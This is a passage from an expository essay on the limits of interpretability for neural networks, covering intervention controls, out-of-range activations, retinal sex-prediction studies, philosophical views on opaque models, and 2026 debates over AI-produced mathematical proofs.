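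Any large change can disturb a network, so interventions need null controls too. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) strengthened directions for particular behaviours in language models, at 109 combinations of settings. It compared them with random directions of the same length, directions calculated from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did. The real directions changed behaviour as intended by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. This shows that the direction matters, but not that the network normally produces the behaviour this way.

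An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. If two units store whether a subject is plural, removing one may change nothing because later layers can use the other. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test" (ablation means removal). A researcher can train a new probe on the altered activations to see whether the information is still there.

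Later layers may also compensate for damage. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare this to zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so it can make that region seem more important to the song than it is.

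#### Activations outside the normal range

Interventions can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations for real inputs always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second input gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce activations outside the region that real inputs occupy, for almost any shape that region might have.

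Leaving the region is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But suppose the next layer has a unit that calculates

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

Inside the circle, x₁ + x₂ never exceeds about 1.41, so this unit is inactive for real inputs, but at (1, 1) its activation is 0.5. If that activation pushes the output towards the answer the researcher expected, the experiment will seem to confirm an explanation that is wrong for every real input.

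Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen ran 1.4 million interventions and could switch the pathways off to see which interventions relied on them. The most vulnerable method searches for the direction that best changes the answer. When the pathways pushed individual units outside their usual ranges, 81–100% of this method's successes relied mainly on the pathways in a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she".

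One test held each later unit within its usual range and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It identified false successes, in which an intervention worked through a planted pathway, with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units had left their ranges. It was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual. Still, it worked better than measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones, which didn't reveal the problem. On the same task, the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successes.

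*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions kept activations about the same length as natural ones and pointing in nearly the same direction. This is a sensible precaution but, given Liu and Chen's results, not a guarantee. The paper also tests its conclusion with five kinds of intervention, which are less likely to share a fault.

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one severe test, where the search could not use the direction that normally carries the answer. The risk seems greatest when someone searches hard for an intervention that works.

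Following the shape of the natural activations can help. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activations in a straight line made the answer jump between non-adjacent days. Moving them along a curve fitted to natural activations took the answer through Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order.

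### Does it hold in the world?

If an eye clinic treats mostly men and its old camera takes dark pictures, a network trained on photographs from this clinic and others will learn that a dark picture probably shows a man's eye. The network does use this pattern, and the pattern isn't a fluke, but it reflects which camera took the picture rather than how men's eyes differ from women's.

Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model can only suggest hypotheses about the world, because the model's computations may differ from the process that generated its data. They recommend testing these hypotheses independently of the analysis that produced them and, where possible, of the model itself.

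Researchers should state their prediction in advance, including what they will measure and which way the difference should go. Otherwise they could try forty measurements and report the best two. They also need new data, because the data that suggested an idea will tend to fit it. A measurement that doesn't involve the network is best. Showing the network more pictures from the same clinic would only repeat its error, but photographing men and women with the same camera would reveal it.

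### From a network to the eye

Researchers have applied many of these steps to networks that infer sex from retinal photographs. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a network with an AUC of 0.97, and eye specialists began to guess how it worked. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports that these guesses ranged from the shape of the blood vessels to traces of mascara.

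Dieck and colleagues trained their own network to tell sex from retinal photographs, with 82.9% accuracy, and used it to test one guess about how such networks do this. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a visible patchwork in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should not classify their eyes as female. It classified 33 of 36 photographs of their eyes as female, so Dieck and colleagues rejected the idea.

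They then covered small parts of photographs with grey squares to see where this changed the network's answer most. The strongest effects were around the optic disc, where the nerve and the main blood vessels enter the eye. After looking at hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angles between vessels tended to differ between men and women. They made an online quiz that taught people to use such features, but its 210 participants averaged only 54%.

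Yamashita and colleagues had already found differences in vessel angles and colour. Dieck and colleagues found no colour difference, probably because they had adjusted their photographs in a way that removed it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues pointed out in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023) that Yamashita's group had compared about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests.

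#### Fourteen hypotheses

Delavari and colleagues used separate sets of photographs to train their network, explore hypotheses and verify them. The network had an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. As a null control, they trained a second network on shuffled labels, and it scored 0.48 and 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.42 runs from 0.35 to just under 0.50, so even a network trained on shuffled labels appeared to differ from chance. The interval accounts only for the choice of test photographs and not for variation between training runs, so training several networks on shuffled labels would have been a better control.

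The researchers looked at maps of the areas that mattered most to the network and at photographs altered to shift its classification towards male or female. The "male" versions gained tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the optic disc became sharper. From these observations, the researchers formed 14 hypotheses, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, then retested the promising ones on 400 others, correcting for the number of tests in the second round. A different network traced the vessels and an ophthalmologist supervised the marking of the optic disc, so the measurements did not involve the sex classifier.

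The table gives the size of each difference between men and women in standard deviations.

| Measurement | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of nodes (points in the vessel network) | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
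| Darkness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |

(The article counts nine promising results in the first round, but its figures show ten. The missing one, vessel coverage around the fovea, doesn't appear in the second round.)

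Every difference shrank in the larger sample. With 100 photographs, a difference had to reach about 0.33 standard deviations to pass, so a true difference of 0.2 could pass only if chance made it look larger. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have overstated the difference in branches about fourfold and reported several differences that the larger sample didn't confirm.

The five confirmed results are probably closer to two separate findings, that men have more visible vessels and that they have a darker area around the optic disc, because more branches usually mean more nodes and more total length. The results for length and coverage only just passed the usual 5% threshold, and the test was slightly too lenient because some patients apparently contributed both eyes. All 500 photographs came from one hospital in Vancouver, which also supplied some of the training data, so a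 test at another hospital would be useful.

#### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to see these features. They showed 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs, and asked which eye was the man's. Both groups then had about 15 minutes of training, in which they saw descriptions and illustrations of the new features and practised on 50 pairs with feedback.

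| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Others | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists had no advantage despite their years of looking at retinas. Participants improved a lot, but everyone received both the descriptions and the practice, so it isn't clear how much the descriptions helped. Branch counts differed by 0.27 standard deviations, so picking the eye with more branches would be right for only about 58% of pairs. Participants must therefore have combined several features or learned something else from the feedback. Still, the researchers could put the features into words, which nobody managed to do for the grandmasters' chess concepts.

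The participants did about as well as the network they had indirectly learned from. Their 66% is directly comparable with the network's AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73, because an AUC also measures success on pairs. The 54% in the earlier quiz isn't comparable because that quiz showed one photograph at a time, which is harder. If the evidence for each sex follows a bell curve, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs.

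Nobody has established that the network uses these features. Delavari and colleagues got their ideas from it, but they didn't remove vessels from photographs or change the network's activations to test whether its answers depended on these features. An ophthalmologist doesn't need this test, because the differences also appeared in new photographs, however the network works. The test matters more to anyone who wants to know what else the networks detect. Poplin's network would be right for about 97% of pairs, so trained people still miss most of what it detects. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features responsible as elusive.

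## Whether an unexplained result can be relied on

Nobody can explain most of what Poplin's network detects in retinal photographs. Anyone who uses such a network has to decide whether its record of accuracy is enough to justify relying on it. Philosophers have argued about this since computers began doing calculations too long for people to follow, and in 2026 mathematicians had a similar dispute about proofs. Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate knowing that a result is true from understanding why.

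### Knowledge that no person can follow

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity applies to both simulations and neural networks, concluded that scientific knowledge need not be limited by human abilities. Astronomers accept that telescopes detect stars too faint for the eye to see, and computers similarly extend what people can work out. If scientists could rely only on calculations that a person can follow step by step, they would have to give up modern weather forecasts despite their good record.

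The comparison with telescopes also suggests that users of a network need some cases where they can check its answer another way, and that those cases must resemble the ones they care about. When Galileo showed Venetian senators distant ships through his telescope in 1609, anyone who doubted it could wait for the ships to come closer. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms did well on weak ones but failed on strong ones without warning. Humphreys' argument therefore supports relying on an opaque process where someone has tested it, but gives much less support elsewhere.

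Henk de Regt sets a stricter standard because he is concerned with understanding. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible if they can see its typical consequences without an exact calculation. Someone who thinks of the gas in a sealed tin as many moving particles can see that heating it makes them hit the walls harder, so the pressure rises. By the gas law, going from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%. A network trained on measurements could also return 10%, but its user would have to run it even to learn whether the pressure goes up or down.

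People can develop some of this skill without a theory. Forecasters learn how a weather model tends to err, and the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves. On De Regt's account, they would have understanding only if they could also explain what they anticipate. That seems a little strict for the grandmasters, who may have learned something real about chess that they can't yet put into words.

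Humphreys and de Regt can both be right, as the long usefulness of Kepler's unexplained ellipses shows.

### Is opacity the real obstacle?

Emily Sullivan thinks the main limit on understanding is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, and that opacity matters less. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs and one that infers sex from images of the retina may be equally opaque. But dermatologists already know a good deal about why cancerous moles look different, so the first network's success fits into an existing explanation. Eye specialists had very little comparable knowledge to explain the second network's success.

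In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe how Sullivan compares neural networks to the highly idealised models that scientists already use. On her view, networks can provide how-possibly explanations, which specify causes that could produce a phenomenon but may not be the real ones.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept this for a weak kind of understanding, in which a person grasps how things are connected, even if only statistically. They reject it for explanatory understanding, which requires an explanation that identifies the actual mechanism. They argue that people would also have to understand the network itself to gain explanatory understanding.

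The retinal research gives some support to both sides. People learned something about eyes from the finding about vessel branches while the network stayed as opaque as before, as Sullivan would expect. But nobody knows whether the network uses the branches, so its success still lacks the kind of explanation Räz and Beisbart want.

Eamon Duede argues that opacity does little harm when a network only suggests a hypothesis and scientists then justify it independently. But if their test is imperfect, the source of the hypothesis still matters. Suppose a test passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, and a network proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Then 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones pass, so 64% of those that pass are true. If only 10 of the 1,000 were true, 8 true hypotheses and about 50 false ones would pass, and only 14% of those that pass would be true. Scientists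 therefore need to know how often the network's suggestions are right, but not how it produces them.

In practice, the independent test that Duede's position relies on may never take place. Biologists will not measure most of the billion proteins with predicted structures. A predicted structure that began as a suggestion can easily become an unstated assumption in a later study, and then its opacity is a concern by Duede's own standard.

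Florian Boge points out that not knowing how a network computes its answer is different from not knowing what it has learned about its subject. A scientist could have a list of every weight and still not know what the network has learned. If the network predicts well by tracking a feature that science has no concept for, nobody can say what the prediction depends on. This would also make it harder to collect the evidence Sullivan says is missing, because scientists couldn't name or measure the feature.

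Clear cases of AI reasoning with unfamiliar concepts are rare so far. The pendulum's odd variables were mostly mixtures of familiar quantities, and all nine features behind the Alzheimer's diagnosis tracked the length of DNA fragments. The retina is a better candidate, because trained people still do much worse than the best network. But the network's extra accuracy might come from adding up many small differences that can each be described in ordinary terms.

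### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Oh and Jin argue that an accurate model and a correct explanation of that model don't together show how the phenomenon works, however good both become. Let f be the process in nature, h the model that scientists train to approximate it, and g a post-hoc explanation, which researchers produce after training to describe h. Researchers measure reliability by comparing the predictions of h with the outcomes of f, and faithfulness by comparing g with h. Neither comparison involves the structure of f, meaning its causes, its mechanism, or what would happen if something changed.

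For example, suppose a builder lays 1 brick on the first day, 3 on the second, 5 on the third and so on. After n days there are n² bricks. A model that squares the number of days predicts every total perfectly, and a perfectly faithful explanation of it is that it multiplies n by itself. But the builder never multiplies anything. This matters if the builder misses the third day and otherwise keeps to the plan, because the total after five days is then

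1 + 3 + 7 + 9 = 20.

The model gives 25 for five days, or 16 if we count only the four days worked.

Oh and Jin apply the same argument to detailed accounts of a network's circuits. These accounts contain more information than a list of important inputs, but the extra information is about the network. An explanation can still supply a hypothesis about the world if scientists have an outside reason to take it seriously, such as an established theory, evidence from similar systems they already understand, or an experiment that could test it.

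This is convincing for models that researchers have tested only on ordinary observations. If the brick model had also been right about missed days and doubled loads, its success would have been evidence that it was keeping a running total. Oh and Jin would probably count such tests as outside evidence, since they say that interventions on the phenomenon can confirm a hypothesis. The dispute would then be partly about how to use the word "reliability". Oh and Jin leave open what makes corroboration good enough.

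### Real and illusory understanding

Mario Krenn and colleagues propose three ways AI could help people understand science. It could act as a microscope, revealing details that experiments can't reach. It could be a source of inspiration, pointing out surprising patterns for people to explain. It could also understand something itself and teach it to people. Building on de Regt's criterion, they suggest that an AI understands a theory if it can recognise the theory's consequences in new situations without exact calculation and can pass this understanding on to a human expert.

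The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's disease is a good example of inspiration. There are fewer examples of teaching. In the chess and retina studies, people designed the lessons, using material from the networks. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof is closer to teaching, because Claude helped write it after helping find the proof, though the guide assumes thirteen hypotheses.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that AI can also make scientists think they understand more than they do. They say researchers may mistake an accurate prediction for an explanation, or believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. Researchers may also treat a system as objective even though its output reflects a particular point of view that comes from its data and designers. If a whole field adopts the same tools, fewer people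 will be using other methods that might reveal a mistake.

De Regt's criterion suggests that the first illusion can be detected by asking researchers, before they run the model, what would happen in an unfamiliar case. A person who understands the phenomenon should at least predict the direction of the effect correctly.

*From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) shows that the conditions for such illusions are spreading. It covers 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that named at least one of 255 machine-learning techniques in the title or abstract. In the health and social sciences, opaque predictive methods are displacing methods that researchers use to understand how variables are related. Deep learning drove the change from 2015 to 2021. Since 2022, researchers have also relied on commercial models whose data and workings outsiders can't inspect.

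The study doesn't measure whether anyone is under an illusion, and its categories are coarse. For example, it always classes logistic regression as a method for inference, although hospitals often use it just to predict risk.

### The dispute in mathematics

William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians should judge their success by whether their work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math" (quoted in Tao, 2026, *Mathematics in the age of AI*). He did not see producing more theorems as the goal in itself.

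*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), written after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, builds on this by distinguishing logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use again. The two kinds used to go together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first having some of the ideas, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede therefore say that OpenAI has provided an answer to the Navier-Stokes problem but not clearly a solution, which would need both kinds of proof.

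Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) similarly distinguish a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value, which is how well it serves the purposes of proofs in mathematics.

An intelligible argument with logical gaps causes trouble too, and Thurston's own work is an example. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that his proofs of one of his great insights about three-dimensional spaces were incomplete, and that this could hold other mathematicians back.

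#### Is running a checker like taking someone's word?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede also argue that proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. In principle, anyone can go through a proof alone.

Someone who believed the Riemann hypothesis because the Lean community vouched for a proof would be relying on testimony. But anyone could download the exported proof and run an independent checker on it, or write a new one. Running a checker is more like using a calculator than asking an expert. It gives no insight into the primes, but it preserves much of the independence that De Toffoli and Duede value.

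#### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement. Tao (2026) posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and it had more than 7,200 signatures within five days.

The medallists do not dispute that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies treating solutions as the goal. In their view, solving problems is only a means to understanding and a sign of it. They worry that producing true-or-false statements ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also criticise rushed announcements that leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work.

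Tao had explained the reasoning in August. Solving a hard problem used to bring other benefits, such as new techniques, trained students and eventually textbooks, so mathematicians could use solutions as a rough measure of those benefits. If companies aim directly at producing solutions, the measure may become unreliable. Once someone has a proof, others still have to verify, explain and absorb it, and work it into the standard theory. AI speeds up the early stages most, so people are left with a growing backlog of later work.

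Tao also thinks that a proof can be too polished. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often marks where the author struggled, so readers know where to slow down. AI-written text can make the hard step look as easy as the routine ones.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He took differences between successive cubes, then differences between those:

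1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6.

He noticed that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to a constant row of n! (for cubes, 3! = 6). This didn't help him with Fermat's Last Theorem, but he later understood the topic much better because he had found the pattern himself. He therefore accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. He declined to sign because some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, and he didn't want to suggest that their attitude is wrong.

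#### Building on a certified answer

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives the most direct reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. In his view, formally verified machine proofs give mathematicians more to build on.

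Testing for primes shows how this can work. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test that compares a number n with a series of smaller numbers called bases. If the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every odd n that isn't prime fails the test for some base below

2(ln n)²,

a limit that Eric Bach established later. For a number with 100 digits, this means trying at most about 106,000 bases. Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis for exactly these functions, so a programmer can now rely on the test without knowing anything about theta lifts. (A slower test that doesn't need the hypothesis has existed since 2002.)

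A certified statement is less useful to a mathematician who wants to prove something similar. Alpöge's theorems don't cover the wider families of functions for which people expect the same result. Anyone who hopes to extend the proof to those families needs to understand its method, because knowing that the original theorem is true only encourages them to try.

Nguyen's comparison with the classification of finite simple groups is also imperfect. No single person had absorbed the whole of that proof, but the mathematicians who wrote each part understood it. When the Riemann proof came out, nobody understood its hardest part. Four days later, Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

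But the formal proof soon helped people look for an explanation, as Sernau's shorter version and Holtz's partial account show. Goedecke (2026) had predicted something like this in September in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, reasoning that it is easier to work out why a statement is true if you aren't worried that it might be false. So "empty triumph" seems too harsh, although the main estimate still lacks a readable proof.

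Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, argues that knowing a statement is true can be very valuable even if the proof is ugly. But if nobody understands what makes it true, there is still work to do, and somebody needs the time and recognition to do it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes a related criticism of the medallists in *Proofs and Prompts*. Long before AI became good at producing papers, universities and journals rewarded mathematicians for how many they produced, and Doğan thinks the declaration should have called for changes to this system.

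### Three decisions

Hardly any of these writers discuss all three cases below, so most of the table extends their arguments to cases they don't discuss. A dash means the argument has little bearing on the case.

| Position | Use a predicted structure to plan an experiment | Cite a theorem with an unread, machine-checked proof | Act on an unexplained medical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys | Yes, for proteins like those in past tests | Yes | Yes, for patients like those in past tests |
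| De Regt | Yes, but it doesn't explain folding | Yes, but it doesn't explain the theorem | Perhaps, but it doesn't explain the illness |
| Sullivan | Yes, because measurements support the link to real proteins | – | Depends on the evidence linking the model to the disease |
| Räz and Beisbart | Yes, but not as an explanation | – | Perhaps, but not as an explanation |
| Duede | Yes, the experiment provides the justification | Yes, the check doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof | Only with independent justification |
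| Boge | Yes | – | With care, since the model may track something unnamed |
| Krenn and colleagues | Yes, as inspiration | Yes, and then look for ideas in it | – |
| Oh and Jin | Yes, as a hypothesis | – | As a forecast, but not as evidence of a cause |
| Messeri and Crockett | Yes, alongside experiments that AI did not suggest | Yes, if nobody mistakes it for understanding | Only if other ways of judging remain in use |
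| De Toffoli and Duede, and the medallists | – | Yes as an answer, but the work isn't finished | – |
| Nguyen | – | Yes | – |

#### A predicted structure

Suppose a predicted structure places three residues in a pocket where a drug binds. A biologist changes each residue and measures whether the drug binds less tightly. If the prediction is wrong, the biologist loses some weeks of work, a risk worth taking with any reasonable hypothesis.

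If binding doesn't change, the residues may not matter to the drug, or they may not be in the pocket. The biologist can't use the predicted structure to tell which without assuming that it is right. A measured structure would help, and so would a separate test of whether the drug binds somewhere else.

#### An unread theorem

Someone who cites a theorem without reading its proof should still read the formal statement and tell readers that the proof is machine-checked. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) holds human authors responsible for the correctness of what they publish, even when they use automated tools. It also suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments, as well as formal verification where appropriate. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

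A strict requirement for a human description would have kept the Riemann hypothesis out of journals for a while. The requirement needn't stop anyone from using the theorem in the meantime, provided they say what they are relying on and are ready to check it again. Idrissi argues that trust in any system needs continuing audits, and the kernel bug of July 2026 is a good reason to include proof checkers in those audits.

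#### A medical prediction

A medical prediction can be accurate and still lead to a harmful decision. Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient who also has asthma to intensive care, where 5% die, though 20% would die without it. Among patients without asthma, who receive ordinary care, 10% die. A network trained on these records will correctly predict that patients with asthma have the lower risk. If doctors respond by sending them home, 20% will die instead of 5%. In the 1990s, researchers found that models trained on real pneumonia records also linked asthma to lower risk.

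The network's test score would not have revealed the danger, because the test patients had received the same care. An explanation that pointed to asthma would have helped, but only because a doctor would know that asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia.

Even without an explanation, researchers can test whether following the network's advice helps patients. They can randomly assign patients to doctors who follow the advice or to doctors who don't, and compare how many survive. Medicine has often accepted treatments on this kind of evidence before anyone knew how they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained its main effect in 1971.

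A trial's result may not hold at a hospital with different patients, equipment or standard treatments. A doctor there who knows what the network responds to can judge which differences matter. Without that knowledge, the hospital has to monitor its own results and perhaps run another trial.
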